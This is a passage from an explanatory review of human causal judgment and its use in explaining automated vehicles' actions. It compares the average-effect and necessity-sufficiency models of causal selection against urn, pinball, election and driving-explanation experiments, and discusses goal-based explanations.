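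In Case B, the van makes a difference only in the 243 versions without a ball, and the ball only in the 135 without a van. The ratio favours the ball, because the ball varies more across the imagined versions, but not by enough to put it ahead of the van. With two independent causes, the fourth step never changes which one comes first. The main causes are the slowing car and the van, as under the necessity-sufficiency model.

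The models differ on whether the ball's score depends on how common vans are. Under the average-effect model, if vans stood on that stretch nine times in ten instead of five, the ball's score would fall from 0.33 to 0.14, because there would be fewer imagined versions in which only the ball could stop the vehicle. Under the necessity-sufficiency model, the score would stay the same.

The value of $s$ matters too, and researchers have obtained quite different estimates of it. Lucas and Kemp found that 0.53 worked best for their own experiments on what-if questions and 0.77 for another researcher's, while a more recent study, described below, puts the typical person at 0.26. The scores move as follows:

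| $s$ | Slowing | Gap | Van | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| approaching 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The slowing car is a strong cause at every value of $s$. The van is equally strong when $s$ is low, but its score falls almost to zero as $s$ rises, because nearly every imagined version then contains both the van and the ball, and removing one rarely stops the braking. (At exactly 1 nothing varies, and the formula is undefined.) Under the necessity-sufficiency model, raising $s$ instead increases the van's score from 0.5 towards 1. The order of the causes within each case never changes, so $s$ doesn't affect an explanation that names only one cause, but it can affect one that names every cause above some threshold.

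### When something influences both the cause and the action

The twins in the second step are often unnecessary because, as Quillien proves, under certain conditions the score equals the correlation between the cause and the outcome across the imagined versions. A correlation is a slope multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations. For two events, the slope is how much more often the outcome happens with the cause than without it. In Case A, the vehicle changes lane in 94.6% of the versions where the car ahead slows and in none of the others, so the slope is 0.946, which equals the average effect.

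The two agree because the left lane is equally likely to have a gap whether or not the car ahead slows. For them to agree in general, the action must not influence the candidate cause, and nothing may influence both. Statisticians call a violation of the second condition confounding. Quillien and Barlev give the example of thunder, which correlates with lightning but doesn't cause it. The full formula gives thunder a score of 0, because adding or removing thunder in a twin doesn't change the lightning.

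Confounding is common in traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle stops if the light is red or the car ahead has stopped. The light is red half the time, and the car ahead always stops for it. When the light is green, the car ahead still stops one time in ten for some other reason. Setting $s$ to 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. The ego vehicle then stops in exactly those versions in which the car ahead stops, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the red light and the ego vehicle's stop is only 0.90, so judging by correlation would make the car ahead the main cause.

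The twins reverse this. Making the car ahead drive on at a red light doesn't get the ego vehicle moving, because it still has to wait for the light. The car ahead makes a difference only when the light is green, so its score drops to about 0.5. The light's score stays at 0.90, since changing the light changes what both vehicles do in nine versions out of ten. Most people would probably also name the light as the main cause.

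Other factors that influence both a possible cause and the action are harder to spot. Rain makes the car ahead brake early and also makes the ego vehicle leave more room. If the ego vehicle signals and a driver in the left lane drops back to let it in, its plan to change lane has influenced both the gap and the lane change.

The error in a plain correlation depends on the situation. Quillien and Barlev asked how much each of the 26 states that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused him to win the presidency. They used tens of thousands of simulated elections from two published forecasts as the imagined alternatives. The full scores and the plain correlations agreed fairly well across the states, at 0.83 with the forecast from *The Economist* and 0.76 with the one from FiveThirtyEight. Apart from this election, Quillien and Lucas looked only at situations without confounding, so there is little evidence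 on whether people correct for it as the formula does. The question has some practical importance because, in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) rank the causes of an automated vehicle's actions by how well they correlate with those actions across simulated drives.

### Causes that hold up when circumstances vary

Quillien argues that people would want a score like this because it identifies "portable" causes, which would also have led to the outcome under other circumstances. The but-for test can't identify them because it treats the slowing and the gap alike. Averaging over many versions of the situation shows how often each would have led to the outcome.

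In *The Psychology of Causality* (UC Santa Barbara), Quillien names prediction and manipulation as purposes of causal judgment. He argues that someone who wants to bring about an outcome but doesn't know the exact circumstances should generally act on the cause with the highest score.

The formula is better suited to predicting an outcome than to changing it. The square of a correlation is the share of the outcome's variation that a factor accounts for, which in Case A is about 81% for the slowing and 14% for the gap. But someone who opens a gap in the left lane changes that factor from 0 to 1, however rarely it varies on its own. The relevant number for that person is the average effect of 0.76, and the standardised score of 0.38 makes opening the gap look much less effective than it is.

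Preferring reliable causes can also conflict with imagining only what is close to the facts. The *Supplementary Information for* Quillien and Lucas's article compares two headache drugs. One cures 25% of all patients, and the other cures 50% of patients with a certain gene variant and nobody else. Half of all patients have the variant, so the drugs are equally effective on average, but the first is more robust. Suppose a patient with the variant takes the second drug and recovers. When people imagine other ways this could have gone, they will mostly keep the variant, since the patient does have it, and the drug works well in those cases. The model therefore seems to favour the less robust drug. Quillien and Lucas add that people may still rate this drug lower, because "the drug cured him" leaves out the gene. The few relevant experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the researcher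 words the question.

### Which variables, and whose probabilities

These scores all depend on which variables are in the model. In Case A the variable is whether the car ahead slows, which happens one time in ten. An engineer could equally well record whether the car ahead is driving below the speed limit. Suppose this is true nine times in ten, and the lane-change rule uses it instead. With $s = 0.73$, the car ahead now scores 0.57 and the gap 0.81, so the gap becomes the main cause. Only the description of the car ahead has changed, and the formula provides no way to decide which description is right.

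Adding variables changes the scores too. If the lane change also requires that no exit is coming up, which is true half the time, the slowing's score falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Combining variables is a bigger problem, because a single variable for "the car ahead slowed and there was a gap" correlates perfectly with the lane change and so scores 1, higher than either of its parts. *Plural causes* argues that people sometimes select several events together as the cause, which counts against simply excluding such combinations.

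Quillien and Lucas acknowledge part of this problem. They note that when someone's houseplants die, nobody considers that the Pope could have watered them, although the plants would have lived if he had. People must somehow narrow down the variables before they imagine alternatives, and the model starts from the narrowed list. It also relies on an earlier step to remove backups. In Quillien's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and one rock arrives first. His formula gives the late rock a positive score because in some imagined versions it would have made the difference. Likewise, the ball in Case B would keep its score of 0.33 even if the vehicle had already been braking for the van when the ball appeared, unless someone first removed the ball from the list.

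The result also depends on whose probabilities are used. In Case A the cause with the lower probability always scores higher, so the main cause depends on whether gaps are rarer than slowing cars. For a commuter who finds a gap one time in twenty, the gap scores 0.67 and the slowing 0.64. The commuter and an engineer who tested the vehicle on quiet roads would name different main causes for the same lane change, though both applied the formula correctly. Even professional forecasters disagree about probabilities. *The Economist* gave Biden's opponent a smaller chance of winning California than FiveThirtyEight did, so California correlates less with Biden's victory in *The Economist*'s simulations.

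The model's answer depends on whose estimates it uses. This is arguably a strength in a theory of human judgment, since people with different experience do disagree about causes, but it makes it harder to build an explanation system, which needs one set of estimates. The vehicle's own estimates may be the most accurate, but the model describes what passengers would say only if it uses the passengers' estimates.

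### What the mind would have to do

Quillien and Lucas's theory concerns which quantity people's judgments track. Their theory leaves open how the mind arrives at that quantity with limited time and memory. Quillien and Lucas do not claim that people go through the four steps, or even that people imagine samples.

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues propose one possible process, an "exogenous sampler", in which people start from the actual situation and make a series of random changes to it. Someone who stops early is still imagining situations close to what happened, while someone who continues long enough ends up imagining situations in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. The tendency to stay close to the actual situation, which Quillien and Lucas represent with $s$, would then result from people stopping early.

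The researchers taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, and collected 56 judgments from each student, including some about which hormone was responsible for another. The sampler matched the judgments about as well as the model with $s$, with an average correlation of 0.68 for both. The model with $s$ was the best fit for 40% of the students and the sampler for 29%. Both models compute causal strength as a correlation, so the result doesn't test whether correlation is the right measure. Their predictions were also clearly off for some judgments and left much of the difference between individuals unexplained. The estimates of $s$ ranged from about 0 to above 0.75, with a median of 0.26, so a single value for all passengers would be a rough approximation.

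Unlike the original model, the sampler predicts the effects of time pressure. A passenger with a second to decide would make fewer changes than an investigator with a week, and would stay closer to what happened. In Case B, the passenger should therefore see the van as a weaker cause of the braking than the investigator does, even if both have the same beliefs about how often vans and balls appear.

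## Experiments that test the two formulas

Under both formulas, the main cause is the slowing car in Case A and the van in Case B. Asking passengers about those cases would therefore test the predictions the formulas share, but it couldn't distinguish between the formulas. Most experiments on causal selection have the same limitation.

### Two causes at a time

The most detailed data on two causes come from a casino game in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019). Participants read that Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes without looking. In the first experiment, he wins a dollar only when the left box yields a green ball and the right box a blue one. In the second, either ball is enough. In every version, he draws both the green and the blue ball and wins. The researchers varied the share of green balls in the left box and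 blue balls in the right box separately, in ten steps from 10% to 100%, which gave 100 versions of each experiment. The first experiment had 999 participants and the second had 1,013. Nearly all of them saw five versions and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the green ball caused Joe to win.

When Joe needed both balls, ratings of the green ball fell as green balls became more common and rose as blue balls became more common. When either ball was enough, ratings of the green ball rose as green balls became more common. In *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) also varied the probabilities of two causes, with 3,020 participants. Participants again favored the rarer cause when both causes were needed and the more common cause when either was enough. The probabilities also affected participants' confidence in their judgments.

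Both formulas imply this reversal. Let $p$ and $q$ be the sampling propensities of two independent causes. If they are joint causes, the necessity-sufficiency model compares $1-p+pq$ with $1-q+pq$, and the average-effect model in effect compares $q(1-p)$ with $p(1-q)$, so the cause with the lower propensity scores higher in both. If they are alternative causes, the comparisons are $p$ with $q$ and $p(1-q)$ with $q(1-p)$, so the cause with the higher propensity scores higher. The formulas therefore rank two independent causes in the same order, whatever the value of $s$.

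The two formulas can still give different-sized scores, and here the casino data slightly favour the average-effect model. Only that model gives the ball in Case B a lower score where vans are common. Participants likewise rated the green ball slightly lower when blue balls were more common and either ball was enough. Morris and colleagues advise caution because Kominsky and colleagues had found no such effect, and because most of this one came from versions in which every ball in the right-hand box was blue.

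People also gave unexpectedly low ratings to events that were certain to happen. When Joe needed both balls and every ball in the left box was green, the average rating of the green ball was 0.27 on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend in the other versions. The necessity-sufficiency model does not produce a sudden drop at that point, but the average-effect model does. With $s = 0$ and half the balls in the right box blue, its score for the green ball is 0.41 when 80% of the left box is green, 0.30 at 90% and 0 at 100%. People's average rating did not fall all the way to 0.

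Among the models that Morris and colleagues tested, the necessity-sufficiency model tied for the highest correlation with average ratings in the first game, at 0.73, and had the highest in the second, at 0.64. They could not test the average-effect model, which did not yet exist. Quillien (2020) later reported that his formula did better than other known models on the same data.

### Teams and an election

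Other existing studies involve more than two causes. Before running their own experiments, Quillien and Lucas applied both formulas to nine earlier studies, including four by Zultan, Lagnado and their colleagues on responsibility within teams. In the team studies, participants read how a team's result depended on its members, and judged how far one member was to blame or responsible for it.

Lagnado and colleagues had explained these judgments with a model that combines how close the member came to deciding the result with how much the team needed that member beforehand. Quillien and Lucas tested each model on conditions they had left out when fitting it, and the average-effect model made smaller errors in all four studies. In one study its typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the Lagnado model, but in the others the difference was only 0.02 or 0.03.

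*Causal judgment in the wild* used the 2020 US election as a test outside the laboratory. The average-effect scores of the states Biden won predicted the judgments of 207 participants well. The election resembles traffic more than the casino game does, because nobody gave the participants probabilities and the results in different states were not independent. But the scores were based on forecasters' probabilities, which may differ from the participants' own.

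None of this showed which formula is better, because the necessity-sufficiency model also fitted the earlier data well. So did the average-effect model with $s = 0$, which ignores what actually happened.

### Four games designed to separate the formulas

Quillien and Lucas therefore designed games with three or more possible causes. In the first three studies, participants played ten rounds in which they drew balls from urns. The software made coloured balls come up about as often as the contents of each urn implied. Participants then saw a round that someone else had played and won. For each coloured ball this player had drawn, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because of that draw.

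**Study 1** used four urns of ten balls each. Two urns had one coloured ball and two had nine. A player drew one ball from each urn and needed at least three coloured balls to win. The player drew four, so no single draw was necessary. In that case, the necessity-sufficiency model multiplies a draw's sufficiency by its sampling propensity, which here favours the common draws, those from the urns with nine coloured balls. The average-effect model favours the rare draws because they decide the game more often. In ordinary rounds, the other three draws include exactly two coloured balls about 75% of the time for a rare draw, but only about 16% of the time for a common one. The 37 participants rated the rare draws 6.45 on average and the common ones 5.35, as the average-effect model predicted.

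A simple preference for rare events would also explain that result. **Study 2a** tested this with three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. The player drew one ball from each urn and needed at least two coloured balls to win. A vehicle that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect an obstacle follows the same rule. The middle urn decides the result in the many imagined rounds where the first urn yields a black ball and the third a coloured one. The average-effect model therefore predicts that the middle draw is the main cause, while the necessity-sufficiency model predicts that it is the draw from the third urn. The 275 participants rated the middle draw highest, at 6.57, followed by the first urn's draw at 5.67 and the third's at 5.20.

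**Study 2b** kept the same rules and changed only the draws. The player drew a black ball from the third urn and won with the other two. The 267 participants rated the rare draw at 7.44 and the middle one at 6.42, reversing the order in Study 2a. Both formulas can produce the new order, but the average-effect model does so only if imagined rounds stay fairly close to the real one, in which the third urn gave a black ball. Participants practised the same game in both studies, so a habit learned in practice can't explain why the judgments changed.

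**Study 3** tested this closeness more directly, with 545 participants. A win required at least one orange ball and at least one purple ball. One urn had 95% orange balls, another had 90% purple balls and a third had 5% purple balls. In one case, the player drew a coloured ball from all three urns. People who ignored what happened would see the 90% purple urn as the main cause, because wins usually depend on it and it fails more often than the orange urn. If people stay close to what happened, they almost always imagine at least one purple ball, so the result depends on the orange ball. Participants rated the orange ball at 7.44, the ball from the 90% purple urn at 6.17 and the ball from the 5% purple urn at 4.11. When the ball from the 90% urn was black instead, they rated the purple ball from the 5% urn at 7.57 and the orange ball at 6.95.

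Both formulas predicted the order of ratings within each version of Study 3. Only the necessity-sufficiency model also predicted how ratings compared between the two versions, so it fitted the average ratings better.

**Study 4** replaced the urns with 23-second clips of a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right to one of two lower flippers, which then sends it into a bucket or off the screen. Each of the 357 participants watched eight clips in which the player won and rated how much the top flipper had caused the win. The average rating was 7.11 when the unused lower flipper pointed away from its bucket, so the player would have lost if the ball had gone the other way. It was 4.95 when the unused flipper pointed at its bucket, so the player would have won either way.

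The two formulas made different predictions about the smaller effects. The average-effect model predicted that the top flipper would seem more of a cause if the unused flipper usually pointed away from its bucket, even though the ball never reached the unused flipper. On a nine-point scale, the ratings were 6.10 when it usually pointed away and 5.91 when it usually pointed at the bucket. The necessity-sufficiency model predicted no difference. It also predicted higher ratings for the top flipper's more usual direction when both routes led to a bucket, but participants rated both directions almost the same. The average-effect model predicted both patterns correctly, although a difference of 0.19 points is probably too small to matter much to a passenger.

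The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average ratings. Study 1 had too few conditions for a meaningful correlation.

| Study | Participants | Average-effect model | Necessity-sufficiency model | Average-effect model with $s = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a and 2b | 542 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 545 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 357 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Each correlation is calculated from only five or eight averages, so its exact value means little. Measured against individual ratings, the two formulas were practically tied in Study 3, and the average-effect model did better in the other two rows. It also got the order right in Study 1, while the necessity-sufficiency model got it wrong. Quillien and Lucas add that Icard and colleagues did not commit to one definition of sufficiency, so a revised necessity-sufficiency model might perform as well.

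### How close imagined alternatives stay to what happened

The last column of the table is the best evidence that people's imagined alternatives stay close to the facts. Setting $s$ to 0 makes the fit much worse in all three rows, while a single value of 0.73 gives the average-effect model its best overall fit. The version that reproduced people's judgments lets each factor separately stay as it was or change. Quillien and Lucas also tried two other ways of keeping the alternatives close to the facts, and neither reproduced the judgments. In one, people either copy the whole event or imagine an entirely new one. In the other, they keep only the alternatives most similar to what happened.

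The value 0.73 has not held across experiments. *Plural causes* (2026) repeated the game from Study 2a with 356 participants and again found that people rated the middle draw highest among the single draws. The best value of $s$ for the average-effect model was 0.89 in this experiment and 0.21 in the paper's second experiment, which used a more complicated game.

In that second game, 311 participants judged rounds in which a player needed two purple balls or two yellow balls to win, with two urns for each colour. When the player drew four coloured balls and won, the average-effect scores correlated with the ratings at 0.45 and the necessity-sufficiency scores at −0.18. When the player drew four white balls and lost, the correlations were −0.38 and −0.42. These rose to 0.82 and 0.87 once the researchers assumed that people mostly treat a loss as requiring every ball to be white, although one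 white ball from a purple urn and one from a yellow urn would have been enough. The researchers added this assumption after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it is right, simply negating the rule for changing lane will not let either formula explain why a vehicle *didn't* change lane.

Quillien, who proposed the average-effect model, is an author of most of these comparisons, including *Plural causes*. He and Lucas preregistered their predictions for Studies 2 to 4, which makes the results more credible, but tests by researchers with no stake in either formula would be more convincing.

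### Unreliable links and distant causes

In all these games, the rules fully determined the result. In traffic, a driver who sees brake lights usually slows, but not always. Causes also form chains, as when a ball makes the car ahead brake, which makes the ego vehicle brake. The experiment with mouse hormones by Rehder and colleagues included both uncertain effects and causal chains. Hormone A usually produced B, and either B or C usually produced D, so A was a distant cause of D while B and C were near ones. D could also occasionally appear without B or C.

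The researchers explain their Exogenous Sampler with a simpler chain, in which cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm that annoys the neighbours. Smoke from the bacon reaches the alarm only under the right conditions, for example if there is no strong draught. These conditions hold with probability 0.67. Someone who learns that there was bacon, an alarm and annoyed neighbours can infer that the conditions probably did hold, which raises the probability to 0.91. The sampler starts from this inference and randomly changes background factors like these. After 12 steps the probability has fallen to 0.73. The sampler then applies the correlation formula to the resulting alternatives and scores the alarm 0.57 and the bacon 0.32 as causes of the annoyance. The bacon scores lower because it is the more distant cause, so the chain between it and the annoyance could have broken in more places.

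The sampler fitted the 47 students' judgments about as well as the model with $s$. A simpler sampler, which changes the observed events instead of the background factors, was the best fit for only 10% of the students. A model that doesn't depend on what happened was the best fit for another 21%. The experiment can't establish which of the two formulas is better, but it shows where the average-effect formula does poorly.

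When a mouse had all four hormones, students judged the distant hormone A more responsible for D than either of the leading models predicted. When a mouse had B but lacked C and D, students gave the missing C less weight than the models predicted. The models also mispredicted answers to what-if questions. Asked about a mouse that had C but not B, students imagined the mouse without C and apparently assumed that B would still be absent, whereas in the models B could appear and produce D.

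The models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the 47 students' average judgments of responsibility, but the correlation with individual students' judgments averaged only 0.73. This gap matters for automated vehicles because they usually have to explain an action to one passenger.

### From urns to traffic

None of these experiments involved traffic. Participants could see how many coloured balls each urn contained and had usually practised, whereas passengers have to judge from experience how often cars slow or gaps open up. Even with the balls visible, 84 of the 275 people in Study 2a later gave a wrong answer when asked how often an urn would yield a coloured ball. The election study suggests that people can judge causes without stated probabilities, at least for an event that the news had covered for months. Errors in estimating probabilities may also matter little in the middle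 of the range, since in the casino game with two joint causes, the preference for rarer events was much weaker between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 than near the extremes.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because in the urn games the order of the draws made no difference and no draw affected another. On the road, a ball that appears half a second after the vehicle starts braking for a van may change how hard it brakes, but not whether it brakes. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues tested judgments about moving objects that collide. Their model distinguishes whether a cause affected the outcome from how it did so, and also considers whether the cause was sufficient and robust. Tests of the two formulas have so far mostly used events that either happen or don't. Quillien and Lucas list causal chains, confounding and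 quantities that vary by degree among the things still to test.

The urn experiments also leave out purpose. Study 3 has the same structure as a lane change that needs a gap and at least one reason to move over. Suppose that in Case A the vehicle would also change lane for roadworks, which have a probability of 0.1, and that there are both roadworks and a slowing car. With $s = 0.73$, the average-effect model scores the gap at 0.68 and the slowing car at 0.32, because either reason would have been enough without the other. The necessity-sufficiency model also gives the gap the highest score. Participants in Study 3 likewise gave the highest rating to the orange ball, which corresponds to the gap. But telling a passenger that the vehicle moved over because there was a gap doesn't explain what the move was for.

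## The view that people explain driving by the vehicle's goals

On one view, people see the vehicle's goal as the main cause of a driving action because they think of the vehicle as an agent that acts for reasons. For example, a passenger who asks what a lane change was for expects an answer that gives a goal, such as "to get past the slower car".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of thinking the intentional stance. Someone who takes it explains and predicts what a system does by assigning it goals and beliefs, as when we say a man went to the fridge because he wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. Taking the stance doesn't require believing the system has a mind. Datteri (2026) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that heads for the kitchen after its battery light comes on. Its owner expects it to go to the docking station and moves a bin blocking the way.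 The owner only needs to know where the robot is trying to go, not how its motors and software work.

### Modes of explanation

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, distinguish four ways, or modes, in which people account for an action. Suppose a car stops at a crossing:

- A teleological explanation gives the goal or purpose of the action. The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross.
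- A mechanistic explanation gives the events and conditions that led to it. The car stopped because pedestrians were crossing.
- A counterfactual explanation says how things could have gone differently. If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped.
- A description restates what happened, as in "the car stopped because it ground to a halt". It explains nothing, but people often offer one when someone asks for an explanation.

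The mechanistic and counterfactual explanations in this example both cite the pedestrians. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians". This describes what would have followed from a different action, whereas the usual counterfactual describes what the car would have done if the cause had been different.

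### Are goals robust causes?

The main argument for treating goals as causes is that a goal leads to the same result in many circumstances. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) illustrates this with a comparison by William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but he climbs over any wall between them. Fritz Heider called this ability to reach the same end by different means equifinality. A car with a navigation system has it too, since it finds another route if a road is closed.

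This argument works better for reaching a goal than for any single step towards it. A driver who wants to get home will get there by one road or another, but will turn left only if the route goes left. Likewise, the vehicle in Case A aims to make good time, but it changes lanes only because the car ahead slows and the left lane has a gap. If the left lane had been full, the vehicle would have stayed in its lane with the same aim.

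The two formulas for selecting a main cause would not select this goal either. Suppose the vehicle changes lane only when it is set to save time rather than energy, and that it has this setting on 95 trips out of 100. With $s = 0.73$, the average-effect model scores the slowing car at 0.88, the gap at 0.37 and the setting at 0.18. The necessity-sufficiency model scores them at 0.95, 0.76 and 0.72. The goal scores lowest because people rarely imagine the vehicle without it. A goal that varies more would score higher. If the vehicle changes lane to reach an exit that it needs on one trip in ten, the goal of taking that exit could easily be the main cause.

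People also seem to favour goals only when the agent has enough control over the result. In two studies reported in *Constraints on equifinality* (McClure, Densley and colleagues, 2001), participants judged goals to be better explanations of common events than preconditions, the things that have to be in place first. For extreme events, which they saw as harder to control, they rated preconditions as highly as goals or higher. A passenger might therefore accept "there was finally a gap" as the explanation of a lane change in a traffic jam, even though the same answer would sound odd on an open road.

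Thinking about goals may also change which other factors people accept as causes. Lombrozo gave 64 people one of two stories with the same structure. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob is about to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on it, and the music starts. The music depended on both women, although only Alice's ball touched the stereo. Participants gave the two women similar ratings as causes when both had acted on purpose, but rated Alice higher when both had acted by accident. People who see a purpose in an event seem to care less about physical contact. In Case A, neither the slowing car nor the gap touches the ego vehicle, so passengers who think of the vehicle as an agent may find it easier to accept them as causes. However, only 16 people read each combination of deliberate and accidental actions, and neither story involved machines with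 goals of their own.

### Two studies of how people explain driving

To test the view, Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 overhead animations, each 5 to 15 seconds long, of a blue car interacting with other road users. In one, it cuts between cars on a highway to reach an exit. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck.

In Study 1, 54 people in the United States each watched seven scenes and learned where the blue car was heading. For each scene, they wrote four answers in their own words: what the car did, why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. The instructions called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and a "car" for the other half. After the researchers removed unusable answers, 1,347 remained.

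In Study 2, 382 other people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the answers to it, excluding plain descriptions. They judged how far each text dealt with the car's goals, with the actions of other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws, and they counted the causes it mentioned. They also rated from 1 to 5 whether the text was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. The ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Between five and seven people rated each of the 986 texts.

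The researchers published the texts and ratings as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD) dataset. Part of it has since been used to test a system that uses simulation to explain driving.

### One scene and nine answers

In the eighth scene, the blue car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks the view round the corner. When pedestrians at a crossing come into view, the car stops for them. The table lists paraphrases of some of the answers, with their average quality scores.

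| Request | High score | Middling score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why these actions, given the goal | It was obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe (4.8) | Turning right made sense for keeping to the main road (3.33) | It was only doing what the directions told it (2.06) |
| What influenced the car | Two waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | Road markings showed that the main road turned right (3.4) | The crossing had a bit of influence (2) |
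| What would change its actions | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have gone faster without waiting, but might have caused an accident (3) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit someone (2.13) |

The best answers to the first two requests scored almost the same, although one names a purpose and the other names events. The poor answers in each row are vague or don't explain the stop. In this small sample, the effort put into an answer made more difference to its score than its mode of explanation did.

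None of the nine answers mentions the building, which was the designers' reason for making the car slow down. The second answer in the "high score" column attributes the slowing to the sharp turn, and raters scored it near the top of the scale. Participants watched from above, so they may not have noticed that the car's view around the corner was blocked. People can therefore rate an explanation highly even when it omits the cause the designers intended. The study can't show what caused the car's actions, because the animations were scripted and no driving software made the decisions.

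### Goals predict higher ratings

How far an explanation dealt with the car's goals predicted its quality score better than any other feature that participants judged. The researchers tested this by removing one feature at a time from their statistical model and measuring how well the rest fitted the ratings. They used the Akaike information criterion, for which a lower number means a better fit. Removing goals gave the worst fit, at 14,262, compared with 14,139 without road layout and laws and 14,108 without other road users' actions. Goals were also the best predictor of trust. Even among texts that answered the other two requests, those with more about goals scored higher.

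This is a correlation, and the same people judged both the content and the quality of each text. Someone who likes an explanation may be more willing to say that it covers the car's goals. The raters in Study 2 also weren't told where the car was going, although the writers knew. A text that mentioned the destination therefore told raters something new, whereas a passenger usually knows it already.

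Comparing the requests gives better causal evidence, because the researchers controlled which request each text answered. Texts about goals scored 0.09 higher than the counterfactual ones (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and texts about influences scored 0.10 higher (0.05 to 0.14). For trust, both differences were 0.04, and the interval for goals included zero. The request about goals produced more purposeful texts than the other requests, but people liked these no better than the texts about influences. This gives little support to the idea that people see the goal as the main cause and external events as secondary.

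The modes were hard to separate, and raters judged that 719 of the 986 texts (73%) contained at least two. One writer said that the car saw the crossing, slowed after the turn, and then stopped so that the pedestrians could cross. People also mentioned purposes when nobody had asked for them. The researchers searched the 361 plain descriptions for phrases such as "in order to" and "wait to", and found at least one in 138 (38%). They take this as a sign that people naturally think of a car as having intentions. However, the most common phrase by far was "wait to", and "the car waited for the pedestrians to cross" could simply describe what happened.

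### Does it matter whether a person is driving?

People did not seem to reserve explanations based on purpose for human drivers. Whether a writer had seen the label "self-driving car" did not help to predict the text's quality score or how purposeful it seemed. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1 for both measures.

However, only the people who wrote explanations saw different labels. The questions in Study 2 referred to a "self-driving car" for everyone. The result therefore shows that people *write* about the two kinds of car in much the same way. Testing whether they would be equally satisfied with "it wanted to let them cross" as an explanation of a human's driving and a computer's would require changing the label for the raters.

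Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, did vary what the raters saw. They showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of a car in eight situations, such as giving way at a crossing, with a short description of each. For 26 of the participants there was a driver at the wheel, and for the other 23 the seat was empty. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of how intentional the car's behaviour was came to 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without. Ratings of possible causes were also similar on average. (Four people in the second group said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the car was driverless.)

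The participants agreed with each other much less about the driverless car. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when everyone gives the same ratings and around 0 when there is no consistency. It fell only from 0.94 to 0.83 for whether a conscious goal caused the behaviour, but from 0.64 to −0.10 for whether something in the car's surroundings caused it. The −0.10 is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but it suggests that explanations could usefully include external causes. Passengers may be able to work out that the car is trying to avoid a collision without knowing what it is reacting to.

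### Counterfactual explanations of a simpler system

The low scores for counterfactual explanations are surprising because earlier research had found that people like them. Gyevnar and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) on an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses facts such as the person's weight, how much they drank and whether they had eaten.

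In the first experiment, participants saw 16 of the app's decisions. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read causal ones, for example that she was under the limit because she had drunk little. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful. The same was true of a second app, which judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle.

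Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the system looks like an agent. In their view, a car moving through traffic looks like one, and a counterfactual about the pedestrians leaves out the car's goal. People accept being told which number would have changed an app's result because an app that applies a few rules to a few numbers doesn't seem to have goals of its own.

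That explanation is plausible, but the two projects also used different tasks. Celar and Byrne changed only the wording of each explanation, from "because" to "if", and kept the content the same. In the driving study, writers giving counterfactuals had to describe changes to the scene that would lead the car to act differently, and the new actions did not have to be good ones. Raters then judged how well the result explained the car's actual behavior. "It could have kept going and perhaps hit someone" meets the request but doesn't explain the stop well. The writers also found the request difficult, especially for the scene with a sharp bend and the one where the car brakes to merge behind a truck. These differences could lower the scores even if nobody thought of the car as an agent. A fairer test would give passengers "it stopped because people were crossing" and "it would not have stopped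 if nobody had been crossing", and compare the ratings.

The experiments with the app also show that a popular explanation isn't always more useful. Participants who had read counterfactuals were no more accurate than the others at predicting the app's decisions in 16 new cases. In a second experiment, participants imagined that the cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive, and counterfactuals made these decisions somewhat more accurate. Byrne (2024) likewise concludes in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* that people's preferences among explanations do not fully match how well they can predict the system.

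### Goals and events often answer different questions

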